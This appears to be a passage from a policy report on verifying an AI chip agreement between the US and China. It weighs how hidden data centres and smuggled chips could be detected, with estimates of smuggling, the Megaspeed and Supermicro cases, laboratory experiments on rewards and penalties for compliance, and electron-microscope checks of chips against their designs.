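The scenario's deal begins later, when there are many more chips. The scenario assumes about 200 million H100-equivalents worldwide at the start of 2029. In the version with a Chinese covert project, that project has about 500,000 of them, or 0.25%. The forecasters' median estimate was higher, about 1.5 million, but that was before they allowed for the chance of detection.

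These numbers are judgements, and the project says its team members had different intuitions about them. "Unambiguous evidence" is also a demanding standard. Washington might have grounds to request an inspection long before it had proof, so the amount China could hide without arousing suspicion is probably smaller. But negotiations over a chip bargain could easily last more than a year, and China could divert chips throughout, with no inspectors present.

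### Cooling and power

Koopmanschap and Barten look for the data centre size below which each detection method stops working. A data centre turns almost all of its electricity into heat that it must remove, so cooling equipment is the best visible clue.

| Capacity in H100-equivalents | Constant power draw | Typical cooling | Where else it is common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers | Very large buildings |
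| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | 43% of US commercial buildings |

A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents can fit into about 2,000 square metres. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones, so a row of towers beside a small building is unusual enough to justify a closer look. The equipment at a site with 1,000 H100-equivalents would not stand out, and a site with 100 fits into a 12-metre shipping container.

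Epoch AI, which maps large data centres from public sources, looks for backup generators and electrical substations. It compares satellite images over time to see when builders clear the land and put on roofs. Scher and Thiergart add infrared images, because a building full of chips that run day and night may stay at nearly the same temperature. But they doubt that satellites can tell an AI data centre from any other kind. China could put undeclared AI chips in a known, ordinary cloud data centre, and only a visit would reveal them.

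Electricity records can also help find data centres because, unlike most commercial buildings, they don't use much less power at night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which probably misses some in China. Smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also draw a large, steady load, so power use can narrow the search but can't confirm that a site is a data centre. In China, state-owned grid companies own the records, and a site that generates its own power would not appear in them.

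China's less efficient chips would make hidden computing capacity slightly easier to find. If an Ascend chip needed twice as much electricity as an H100 for the same computing, a 10 MW site would hold only 5,000 H100-equivalents, and a hidden project would need twice the cooling for the same capacity.

### A test with satellite images

The best evidence for the 10 MW limit comes from a classifier that Joshua Clymer built in 2025 to pick out data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in its test sample but missed all four sites below 10 MW, which were 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW.

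Four sites are too few to show that small data centres are invisible. A classifier that found just over half of them would still miss four in a row about 5% of the time. The sample also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the real detection limit could be well below 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. However, nobody was trying to hide these data centres from satellites, as a violator would.

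False alarms also matter when a search covers a whole country. If China had a million large buildings and the classifier wrongly flagged 1% of them, analysts would have 10,000 innocent sites to check. If electricity records independently cleared 95% of those, 500 would remain. That is still a lot for inspectors, but manageable for analysts with better images.

### Ownership records and informants

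Researchers can also trace chips to their owners. Epoch did this for 15.7 million of the 20.2 million frontier chips, although the large sites it had mapped held only 15% of the total. Of the other 4.5 million, it could attribute 1.12 million to China but not to particular owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the 4.5 million, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat that million as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster.

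A limit of a million does not constrain China much, because it is half of the country's estimated capacity. Small sites are also harder to find in documents. According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch warns that some data centres are too obscure to appear in news reports or databases, and that the many sites below 100 MW could together provide significant computing capacity. The classifier began to fail only when sites were as small as 10 MW, so images can find data centres that documents miss.

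Detection through informants depends less on physical signs than any other method. Builders, technicians, suppliers and officials would all know something about a covert project, and the chance of a leak rises with their number. As an illustration, if each had a one in a thousand chance of talking to a foreign government in a given year, a project with 500 such people would have a 39% chance of a leak that year, and one with 2,000 would have an 86% chance. This calculation assumes that people decide independently, but people who share the same fear of punishment will not. In the online discussion of *AI 2040*, one critic guessed that espionage would have a more than 70% chance of exposing a covert project.

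### When China is trying to hide the site

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that outsiders can find most sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents or more if no one deliberately conceals them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. They cannot rule out concealed sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think hiding a site near the upper end would be difficult. They describe concealment as under-investigated, so their conclusion reflects the lack of research more than evidence about how often hiding would work.

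Putting the chips under the sea would remove most of the visible signs of a data centre. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, conclude that an underwater data centre of 100,000 H100-equivalents might escape notice completely once it was running. But they think satellites would be much more likely to detect its construction or maintenance, which would need specialised shipyards and cable-laying ships. They consider underground sites and disguised industrial buildings easier ways to evade a treaty.

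China could also divide the chips among many small sites, which would make each site harder to find but give searchers more chances to find one. If 100,000 H100-equivalents were spread over ten sites, each with a 30% chance of discovery in a year, searchers would have a 97% chance of finding at least one. With 100 sites and a 2% chance for each, they would have an 87% chance. Splitting up the chips therefore lowers the overall chance of discovery only if the chance of finding each site falls faster than the number of sites rises.

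If hidden capacity were split equally among 100 sites, finding one would expose only 1% of it, and Beijing could blame a local company. Small sites would be better suited to a military running existing models than to a project training a new one, because training across distant sites needs fast connections or methods that work without them.

### Combining several methods

An inspector does not need any one method to be reliable. If the methods fail independently, the chance that at least one finds a site is

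*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)…(1 − *pₙ*),

where each *p* is one method's chance of success. Suppose that satellites have a 50% chance of finding a site, purchase records 40%, power data 30% and informants 25%. All four would miss it with probability 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.75, or about 16%, so together they would have an 84% chance of finding it.

The danger is that the methods may fail together. A disguised building with its own power plant could defeat both satellites and electricity records, and a government that hides the building well will probably also control its purchases and staff. To see the effect, imagine that half of violators are careless and half are careful:

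| Method | Careless violator | Careful violator | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| Purchase records | 70% | 10% | 40% |
| Power data | 55% | 5% | 30% |
| Informants | 40% | 10% | 25% |
| At least one method | 99% | 31% | 65% |

Each method has the same average success rate as before, but the chance of detection falls from 84% to 65%. Against a careful violator it is only 31%. A state that planned its diversion a year in advance would presumably be careful, so tests on data centres that nobody tried to hide would overstate the chance of catching it.

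The same caution applies to repeated searches. A 10% chance of detection each year adds up to 65% over ten years if the searches are independent. But a building that looks ordinary in this year's satellite images will probably look ordinary in next year's. New informants, repairs and better instruments give searchers new chances of detection.

### What a hidden 1% would be worth

Today, 1% of the world's AI chips would be about 200,000 H100-equivalents, twice what O'Gara and colleagues described as typical for a frontier developer in 2025. That would be enough for a serious AI programme, but whether it would give China a lead depends on how everyone else used the remaining 99%.

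A hidden project would start far behind if the agreement let declared development continue. The AI Futures Project argues this about its own plan, which lets the world's computing capacity keep growing in monitored data centres. A co-author writes that a covert project with 100,000 chips would gain little strategic advantage under that plan but might gain one under a complete shutdown. Nobody else would be advancing during a shutdown, so even a slow project could eventually get ahead. An agreement that only put governance features on Chinese chips would be closer to that plan than to a shutdown, because American companies would keep developing AI. An agreement that also limited training would make hidden chips more valuable.

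*AI 2040* projects that a covert project would need more than a decade to reach superintelligence. In the version of the scenario without a deal, companies get there in 2031, only about a year after the deal would have taken full effect. A reader asked why the covert project would take so much longer, and an author replied that it would have about 500,000 H100-equivalents, roughly 1/200 of the 100 million or so that companies would otherwise be using for AI research.

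If computing power were all that mattered, the remaining year's work would take the covert project 200 years. Better algorithms shorten this by getting more out of each chip. If they multiply the chips' efficiency by *g* every year, the project needs *T* years, where

(*gᵀ* − 1)/ln *g* = 200.

For a project with 1% of the world's chips, or 2 million, the 200 becomes 50.

| Yearly gain from better algorithms | Years needed with 0.25% of the world's chips | Years needed with 1% |
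|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 50 |
| 1.5 times | 10.9 | 7.5 |
| 2 times | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| 3 times | 4.9 | 3.7 |
| 6 times | 3.3 | 2.5 |

This calculation is much simpler than the forecasters' own model and assumes that progress is proportional to computing power. It still shows that algorithms can matter more than the number of hidden chips. Raising the yearly gain from better algorithms from 1.5 times to 2 times helps the covert project slightly more than quadrupling its chips. The scenario's figure of "more than a decade" therefore depends on slow algorithmic progress.

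Chip failures would slow the project. One critic of the scenario thought most AI chips break after about five years of use. If a fifth of the hidden chips failed each year and China could not replace them, the 10.9 years in the table would become 19.9. With threefold yearly gains from better algorithms, 4.9 years would become only 5.9, because the gains would far outweigh the failures. An undeclared production line would let China replace failed chips, which is one reason to keep checking the fabs after the first declaration.

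Better algorithms would also make the project easier to hide. If the computing needed for a dangerous system halved every year, work that takes 100,000 H100-equivalents now would take 10,000 in a little over three years and 1,000 in under seven. The site would then be too small for satellites to pick out as a data centre. More efficient chips have a similar effect because they fit more computing into a 10 MW building. For this reason, Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for hidden sites to fail before other kinds of verification. Checks on declared chips do not get weaker as a dangerous system needs less computing, but they have to cover more sites.

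The AI Futures Project's answer is to let the number of chips grow but slow the progress of algorithms, because a covert project could copy a published algorithm but not 100 million chips. The plan would also require companies to publish their research, which would give the covert project each new idea. The authors hope that companies will invest less in ideas they cannot keep to themselves, but one author has conceded that most of the slowdown would have to come from regulation.

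Some readers doubt that regulators could slow algorithmic progress enough. One predicted that they could slow it by half at most, because officials would struggle to recognise a dangerous advance and governments would hesitate to confront each other over it. If the unregulated gain were sixfold a year, slowing it by half would leave a gain of about 2.4 times a year. The project with 0.25% of the world's chips would then need about six years, rather than the decade the plan relies on.

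### Can the estimates be trusted?

Critics of *AI 2040* object that nobody can verify the starting point. Friedman argues that a supposedly trustless system still has to trust each country's first declaration, the monitoring equipment and the inspectors. This could be a serious problem in China's case because of smuggled chips. Epoch AI estimates with 90% confidence that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, so China's total could be between about 1.6 million and 2.9 million. If China had 2.9 million and declared 1.6 million, it would be hiding 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than 6% of the world's stock, and public estimates could not disprove its declaration.

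That is several times the AI Futures Project's upper figure of 1.4%. For the project's range to hold at today's scale, American intelligence would have to know much more about China's chips than Epoch does. This is plausible, since Epoch relies on public evidence such as indictments and news reports, but nobody outside government can check it. The range could also become more realistic by 2029 if legal production grew enough to make today's smuggled chips a tiny share of the total.

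Friedman's second objection is that much of the equipment does not exist. The project's assessment found that core work on physical inspection, honest reporting and large-scale monitoring had not started or was not on track. Yet the plan is to cover about 99% of the world's AI computing within roughly three years.

An Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), is more hopeful. Using deliberately pessimistic technical and political assumptions, it found that countries could verify compliance with rules on AI work in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. They would have to design special-purpose verification hardware and install it there. This answers the objection for declared sites, where inspectors know where to put the hardware, but does little to help them find undeclared ones.

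The AI Futures Project relies partly on better future technology to detect hidden sites. One author says that by 2040 the two governments in the scenario are very confident that no covert project exists, thanks to tools such as reliable lie detectors. But one of the authors put the chance of getting such lie detectors in that scenario at only about two thirds. The project also argues that a covert effort with 500,000 H100-equivalents would very likely be found even without lie detectors, though its members are less sure of this. Koopmanschap and Barten's findings support that argument more strongly if the chips are in a few large sites than if they are in hundreds of small ones.

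Political decay of the agreement is harder to address with technology. The project estimates that the agreement has about even odds of lasting ten years in good order, and the covert effort it describes needs longer than that to succeed. Beijing would therefore have to consider that the agreement might well end before a covert effort succeeded. That makes a hidden lead less attractive but hidden chips more useful as insurance, and China would not need to run the chips for them to serve that purpose. Chips in storage draw no power and need no cooling, so searchers could not find them with satellites or electricity records and would have to rely on production records and informants.

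## What the US export restrictions have shown about smuggling and refused offers

American officials already face the problem of finding hidden American chips. The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later, and smugglers have since moved large numbers of chips into China. The restrictions are therefore a real example of a ban. Washington has also licensed some sales since 2025, and Beijing's reaction shows how one government has responded to an inducement.

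### How many chips got through

Epoch AI's median estimate is that 660,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China through 2025, which is about a third of China's computing capacity and 3% of the world's. The top of the AI Futures Project's range for what China could hide at the start of an agreement was 1.4% of the world's capacity. Publicly alleged smuggling cases total almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. The true number could be lower even than that, because courts have yet to test most of the allegations and some of the chips may never have reached China.

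Epoch estimated total smuggling in two ways. In one, it added up the chips allegedly diverted from lawful supply chains, discounted that figure for error, and divided it by the share of smuggling it thought had become known. Supermicro, an American server maker, and Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, account for almost nine tenths of the alleged total.

A rough calculation using the midpoints of Epoch's ranges counts three quarters of the alleged Supermicro chips and half of the Megaspeed ones. Adding all of the others gives 191,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch assumed that about 80% of the reporting was accurate, which reduces the count to 153,000. If that is 25% of all smuggling, the total is about 610,000. Epoch's full simulation gives a median of 530,000 for this method.

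Most of the uncertainty in the result comes from the 25% detection rate, which nobody has measured. Epoch based it partly on detection rates for tax evasion, which it puts at 25%, and corporate fraud, which it puts at 33%. Its main text gives a 90% range of 10% to 80%, while one of its notes gives 10% to 60%. In the rough sum, a rate of 10% would put the total at 1.5 million, 60% at 255,000 and 80% at 191,000.

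This rate is also cumulative, while *p* in the compliance condition is the probability of detection per year. If a typical scheme had been running for two years, a 25% chance that it had been detected would mean about 13% a year. That is close to the 10% in the earlier examples, but both numbers are assumptions, so the match doesn't support either.

Epoch's other method estimated smuggling from sales inside China, where selling the restricted chips is legal. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, each handling between 204 and 12,000 chips a year. For example, 75 sellers handling 1,600 chips each would sell about 120,000. Epoch thought about 82% of smuggled chips passed through such sellers, which would raise the year's total to roughly 145,000. Over both years, the method's median estimate was 700,000 H100-equivalents.

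Epoch averaged the two methods and got a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, which is narrower than either method gave alone. The narrower range would be justified if the two methods' errors were unrelated, but both rely heavily on the same journalists, and some of the same chips probably appear in both, so the true uncertainty is probably wider.

Two other estimates are lower. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS also found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' claimed stock implied about 100,000 H100s, though CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable. ChinaTalk extended the estimate to 2025.

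| H100-equivalents smuggled | 2024 | 2025 | Both years | 90% range for both years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as converted by Epoch AI | 103,000 | – | – | – |
| ChinaTalk | 140,000 | 312,000 | 452,000 | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 | 480,000 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Both estimates draw on CNAS, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks. ChinaTalk took its 2024 figure from CNAS by counting each chip as one H100, and Epoch AI adapted CNAS's model of the Chinese market. Much of the remaining gap comes from the mix of chips in 2025. Epoch thinks about half were from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, whose B200 is equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. A single news story can also change the totals. ChinaTalk raised its 2025 median from 240,000 to 312,000 after prosecutors announced the Supermicro case.

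### How Megaspeed came to light

Megaspeed was founded in 2023 as an offshoot of 7Road, a Chinese company. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips in hardware worth $4.6 billion. The Department of Justice (2026) disclosed in a joint statement with the Commerce Department that Commerce had noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation in 2024. Singapore began its own inquiry in February 2025 into possible false declarations about server purchases (Greenwood and Cameron, 2026, *Trump Admin Threatens Action Against Megaspeed Amid Nvidia Scandal*).

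In May 2025 Commerce asked Nvidia for its sales records. In June Nvidia put Megaspeed on a "no sell" list, and American agents visited the company with Singaporean police. The case became widely known only that October, through the *New York Times*. A few days later US Senator Cotton (2025) asked Commerce in a letter to investigate Megaspeed, which Commerce had been investigating since 2024.

Nvidia's inspections did not establish where all of Megaspeed's chips were. Its staff catalogued equipment with about 86,000 chips, some 50,000 fewer than Megaspeed had imported. In December 2025 Nvidia said it had checked further warehouses that held the missing hardware, but it did not say how many chips it had found there. Nvidia told the US government it had visited eight data-centre operators, but two of them said they had no Megaspeed equipment, according to *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia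 chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026), which relays Bloomberg's reporting.

Malaysian trade records also show that Megaspeed imported at least another 17,544 advanced chips in November 2025, five months after the "no sell" decision. Nvidia told the *Wall Street Journal* that its ban remains in place and that the Commerce Department has since allowed it to send parts and replacement components.

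Commerce later paused its inquiry at the Justice Department's request, and as of November 11, 2026, nobody had reported charges against Megaspeed or Nvidia (EconoTimes, *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has accused Commerce of ignoring reports that Megaspeed was moving Nvidia technology to China, according to AFP's *US confirms probing Megaspeed over chip exports* (2026).

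Officials became suspicious within about a year of the company's founding, but two years later the public still doesn't know whether the 50,000 chips are in China. These were American chips in countries friendly to the United States, and the seller had records of them. Location checks, which CNAS recommended for catching smugglers, would have helped a great deal.

The Supermicro case has moved further through the courts. Prosecutors brought charges in March 2026, some 29 months after they say the scheme began, in about October 2023. They allege that three people conspired to divert $2.5 billion worth of American AI technology. One of them, a contractor, pleaded guilty in October (China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026)). A co-founder of the company denies the charges (Constantin's *Super Micro case fixer pleads guilty to sending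 AI servers to China* (2026)). The indictment explicitly accounts for only $510 million worth of servers reaching China, but Epoch AI interprets other passages to mean that at least half of the total arrived.

Delays this long would weaken deterrence under a bargain, though not as much as halving the chance of detection would. If deliveries of a metered supply continued for two years after inspectors found a violation, the threshold in the earlier example would fall from 0.90 to 0.73.

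### What smugglers earn, and what Beijing stands to lose

Smuggling is profitable because restricted chips sell for much more in China. Epoch AI lists one order that cost about $50 million at the manufacturer's price and sold for $103 million, and another that cost $180 million and sold for $230 million. CNAS estimated that smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from three reported cases, while the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency responsible for export controls, had about $55 million a year to enforce them.

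Legal supply appears to affect smuggling quickly. When Washington restricted Nvidia's H20 in April 2025, buyers lost their main legal source, and the *Financial Times* found that smugglers brought in more than $1 billion worth of chips over the next three months. Demand on the grey market seemed to fall after Washington lifted the restriction in July, though Epoch AI could not tell whether it later recovered. The evidence is thin, but it suggests that a steady legal supply would reduce private cheating under a bargain. However, if buyers disliked a governance feature, Ascend chips without it would sell for more than those with it, and Chinese companies would have a reason to make ungoverned chips even without orders from Beijing.

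None of this shows how the Chinese state would treat a promise of its own. Because China never agreed to the American restrictions, smugglers who evade them break American law but no Chinese commitment. Beijing also loses no benefits when American agents catch a smuggler, so *L* in the compliance condition is zero and Beijing has no reason to stop a trade that brings it useful chips. Under a bargain it would have benefits to lose, so the volume of smuggling probably overstates how much private cheating it would tolerate.

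A state that cheated, however, would be harder to catch than a smuggler, because it would not need to advertise its chips. Journalists found much of the grey market through such advertisements.

The line between private and state action may be less clear in Megaspeed's case. Slashdot's *Did Alice Jensen's Megaspeed Bypass America's Controls on Exporting Nvidia Chip* (2026) quotes a comment to CNN that it is hard not to see a state-sponsored network in the company's rise. US officials suspect a former executive of working for Chinese intelligence, and China denies the espionage claims. If the suspicion is right, Beijing is willing to organise secret purchases to get around another country's rules, but the case doesn't show whether it would also evade an agreement that it had signed and was profiting from.

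### Licensed chips that did not move

China readily bought legal Nvidia chips while it could. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s before April 2025, equivalent to 224,000 H100s in computing speed. The H20 has only about 15% of the computing speed of Nvidia's H200, but its fast access to memory suits it to running trained models.

After Washington lifted its restriction on the H20 in July 2025, Beijing summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors and then restricted H20 imports itself. That December, Trump offered the H200, which is more than six times as fast as the H20.

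Washington cleared about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, or about 750,000 in all. According to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026), the first reports found that none had shipped, an American trade official said in July that very few had, and Chinese customs was still blocking them in September.

Some chips got through that autumn before Nvidia stopped shipping, but several companies had each received only about 10,000, or 13% of what their licences allowed. For most of the year, the chips that Washington had agreed to sell were held up pending Beijing's permission.

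### The rule of November 2026

Chinese companies could also lawfully rent restricted chips in other countries. ChinaTalk estimates this rented capacity at about 1 million H100-equivalents, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million. That is higher than each of its estimates for smuggling, legal imports and Chinese production, but it is also the least certain of the four.

The Commerce Department's rule of November 2026 targets this source. Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the limit is 12 million points on an American scale of processing performance, added up across linked data centres. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. Data centres that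 already exceed it have 90 days from November 19 to obtain a licence. The rule makes exceptions for content recommendation systems and for renting in US data centres.

BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. This is an unusual statement for an agency to make about its own regulation, and it is consistent with the dispute between Treasury and Commerce over Megaspeed.

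An agreement that only put features on Chinese-made chips would not cover the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Rented chips are easier to check than chips in China because they are in countries where Washington has more influence. But if Chinese companies could do their most sensitive work on them, Beijing would give up less by accepting features on its own chips, and Washington would gain less from the agreement.

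The rule also tested a small, unwritten exchange within the trade truce, in which Washington holds off on new technology restrictions and China keeps critical minerals flowing, according to *China weighs response to new US AI chip curbs* (Stan, 2026). American officials had complained that shipments of rare-earth magnets were arriving too slowly, and China's foreign ministry said the new rule went against the two sides' consensus. Nobody had written down how fast the magnets should arrive or what counted as a new restriction, so each government could accuse the other of a breach but neither could prove one. The truce survived, but the summit in Shenzhen that week left the disputes over AI chips and export controls unresolved, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

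### Why Beijing held the chips back

Fear of dependence is one plausible reason for Beijing to refuse the H20, since Washington had already cut off sales of the chip once. But chips keep working after the supplier stops selling them, so the same fear might equally have led Beijing to import as many as possible while it could, as Huawei did with foreign memory before the December 2024 controls. The fear explains a refusal better if officials worry that engineers who keep writing software for Nvidia chips will need more of them.

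Beijing may also be protecting Huawei and other Chinese chip designers. Reports that it tied some approvals to purchases of Chinese chips support this explanation. So does China's willingness to buy foreign chipmaking equipment freely, with imports reaching a record in 2025. Equipment creates at least as much dependence as finished chips do, but it helps Chinese chipmakers instead of competing with them. Tolerating smuggling is also consistent with this motive, because smuggled chips at up to twice the normal price threaten Huawei's sales less than 750,000 licensed ones would. Limiting access to foreign chips hurts China's AI developers. CNAS found that they had used Chinese chips to train only two of 22 notable models for which the hardware was known.

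Beijing may instead be refusing chips as a bargaining tactic. It restricted the H20 and within months received an offer of the H200, so officials could reasonably conclude that refusing brings better offers. But Nvidia's lobbying may explain the better offer just as well. Washington also kept export controls out of the talks in May and September 2026, which gave Beijing little chance to state its terms. The gradual release of chips in the autumn is consistent with bargaining, but also with wanting to fill a temporary shortage without hurting Huawei.

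Protecting domestic firms is the motive that explains the most, in particular why China refuses chips but buys machines. But the motives can coexist, and different ministries may have different ones. Under any of them, an inducement can be worth much less to Beijing than to the Chinese companies that would receive it. The *v* in the compliance condition is the inducement's value to the government, which decides whether to cheat. If Beijing valued a year's licensed chips at a quarter of what its companies would pay, the threshold of 0.9 would fall to about 0.23 of the companies' price.

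The right offer depends on Beijing's motive. A government protecting its chip designers should welcome memory, servicing and spare parts, which those designers need. One that is bargaining might accept finished chips on better terms. A government that fears dependence is the hardest to satisfy, because an inducement supplied over time deters cheating only if the supplier can cut it off, and such a government would object to giving the supplier that power. Washington could learn more about Beijing's motive by offering a small, steady supply of servicing and seeing whether Beijing accepts it.

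## Experiments on rewards for compliance and on checking finished chips

Washington offered China the H200 only once, so nobody can tell how Beijing would have answered a different offer. Laboratory experiments can vary the offer but are less realistic. Paid volunteers play a simple game many times, and researchers change one rule and compare the results. Engineers have also run controlled tests of ways to tell whether a factory built a chip as designed.

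### Bonuses and fines

In the inspection game, theory predicts that fines reduce violations and that a bonus the inspector pays only after finding compliance increases them. *Encouraging Compliance* (Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues, 2014) tested both predictions. Fines did reduce violations, and bonuses did less harm than predicted.

In a follow-up experiment, the same two players met repeatedly, as governments do. In *Discretionary Sanctions and Rewards in the Repeated Inspection Game*, Nosenzo, Offerman and colleagues (2016) recruited 178 people at the University of Nottingham and paired them as employer and employee for at least 70 rounds. Working cost the employee 15 points and earned the employer 40. The employer paid a wage of 20 unless an inspection, which cost 15, caught the employee shirking.

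After a round, some employers could also spend up to five points on a fine or a bonus for the employee. Each point spent took away or added three of the employee's points.

| Employer's extra tool | Rounds with shirking | Rounds with inspection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 70% |
| Fine, only after an inspection | 29% | 56% |
| Bonus, only after an inspection | 29% | 76% |
| Fine at any time | 29% | 55% |
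| Bonus at any time | 15% | 32% |

For a single round, theory predicts 75% shirking in every row, because a selfish employer would never pay to use the extra tools. Shirking was much lower than that even in pairs without the tools, perhaps partly because repeated rounds give both players a reason to build trust.

The 15% in the last row is a poor guide to a chip bargain because employers could tell from their own earnings whether the employee had worked, even when they had not inspected. Washington would have no similar way to tell whether China's chips complied. A metered inducement is closer to the bonus paid after an inspection, which reduced shirking to 29% but required the most inspections. Fines worked as well with fewer inspections, but the employer kept all the extra earnings they produced instead of sharing them with the employee, as happened with bonuses. Beijing would not sign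 a bargain that gave it nothing.

The bonuses also worked only when they were worth more to the employee than they cost the employer. In further sessions, where each point the employer spent changed the employee's earnings by only one point, neither tool made a significant difference. This favours inducements that cost the United States little but are valuable to China, such as servicing a machine that would otherwise stand idle.

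Withholding an earned reward may reduce later compliance. Employees who had worked and were inspected but got no bonus shirked in 27% of the following rounds, compared with 7% to 18% after a bonus. Employees caught shirking in an inspection shirked again about half the time, whether or not the employer fined them. Some of this probably reflects differences between people, since habitual shirkers get more fines. But if Washington held up deliveries that China had earned, China might well comply less.

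### Heavier penalties

The inspection game also predicts that a heavier penalty reduces inspections but doesn't change the violation rate. Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, tested this with 196 students at the University of Leipzig. Half could steal from one another, and the other half could pay to inspect. A thief gained 5 points from each theft. The penalty for getting caught was 6 points in 15 rounds and 25 points in the other 15.

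*Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making* (Rauhut and Junker, 2009) reports results from two versions of the experiment, one with the light penalty first and one with the heavy penalty first. The observed ranges below span the middle half of the rounds in both versions.

| Penalty | Theft, predicted | Theft, observed | Inspection, predicted | Inspection, observed |
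|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 points | 50% | 54–72% | 83% | 48–64% |
| 25 points | 50% | 33–52% | 20% | 31–56% |

The heavier penalty reduced inspections, but by much less than predicted, and it also reduced theft. *Crime and Punishment* (Rauhut 2006), an early analysis of the data, estimated the reductions at 15 percentage points for inspections and 21 for theft.

Many players also made choices that lowered their expected earnings. With the heavy penalty and a 40% inspection rate, a theft lost 5 points on average (5 − 0.4 × 25), but players still stole in a third to a half of cases. With the light penalty and a 55% inspection rate, a theft gained 1.7 points on average, yet more than a quarter of decisions were honest. Rauhut and Junker could reproduce this pattern in a simulation only by making the players' decisions about half random.

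If governments behave anything like this, an inducement that only just meets the compliance condition, making cheating barely unprofitable, would still leave a good deal of cheating. Negotiators would therefore want an inducement larger than the condition requires.

*Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (Rauhut 2015), an experiment with 200 new participants, found that giving inspectors larger rewards for catching thieves also reduced theft, as theory predicts. The larger rewards led to more inspections too, which theory does not predict. If American officials might prefer not to find violations, rewarding the inspection agency for those it finds should help, although it would also tempt the agency to raise false alarms.

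*Opening the Black Box* (Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach, 2026) reports an online experiment on how would-be violators judge their chance of getting caught. It had 675 participants, almost a third of whom were not students. One member of each group of three could take money meant for charity, knowing the penalty but not the chance of detection. When another player had deliberately chosen a high penalty, the enforcers usually chose a higher chance of detection too, but the would-be takers' estimates of that chance did not change with the severity of the penalty. Harsh penalties in a chip agreement might therefore do little to persuade Beijing that inspectors will look hard. Announcing the inspection rate, and sticking to it, would be more convincing.

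### From students to governments

These experiments are best at testing the theory. The players knew every payoff and had only two choices, yet they did not mix those choices in the predicted proportions. There is little reason to expect officials in Washington and Beijing to do so when their situation is much less clear. The results therefore weaken the theoretical argument that bigger rewards and penalties are useless.

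The experiments are much weaker evidence of how often China would cheat. The Nottingham players earned about £13 each, and a violation meant one round of low effort, whereas China could gain a stock of chips that would last for years. A government also has analysts to work out the odds, which could bring its behaviour closer to the theory, though rival ministries could have the opposite effect. China would also get less practice than the players, since 70 rounds would take more than 17 years if the United States released supplies every three months.

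Every inspection in these games revealed the truth, but a chip inspection might not, because a chip can look right and still not do what the agreement requires.

### Comparing a chip with its design

One way to check a chip is to grind and etch away the silicon from the back, photograph the circuits with an electron microscope and compare the pictures with the design files. Puschner, Moos and colleagues tried this on four chips from successive manufacturing generations in *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023). They could not alter existing chips, so, as Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains, one researcher made small changes to the design files and the others looked for mismatches without knowing where the changes were.

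| Generation | Changes found | False alarms | Area photographed | Microscope time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 10 of 10 | 136 | 2.1 mm² | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 10 of 10 | 6 | 1.8 mm² | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 10 of 10 | 15 | 1.1 mm² | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 7 of 10 | 360 | 1.0 mm² | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of 40 changes among 3.4 million cells, the small standard circuits that make up a chip. All three misses were on the newest chip, where one working cell had been replaced with another. Dust caused many of the false alarms, and the university expected cleaner rooms and specialised microscopes to improve the results.

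In *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026) reanalysed the same pictures with better software and detected all the changes. But they found that some cells with different functions look the same in such images, and that this happens more often in newer generations. They suggest that designers of sensitive chips avoid those cells, and a chip agreement could make that a condition of approving a design.

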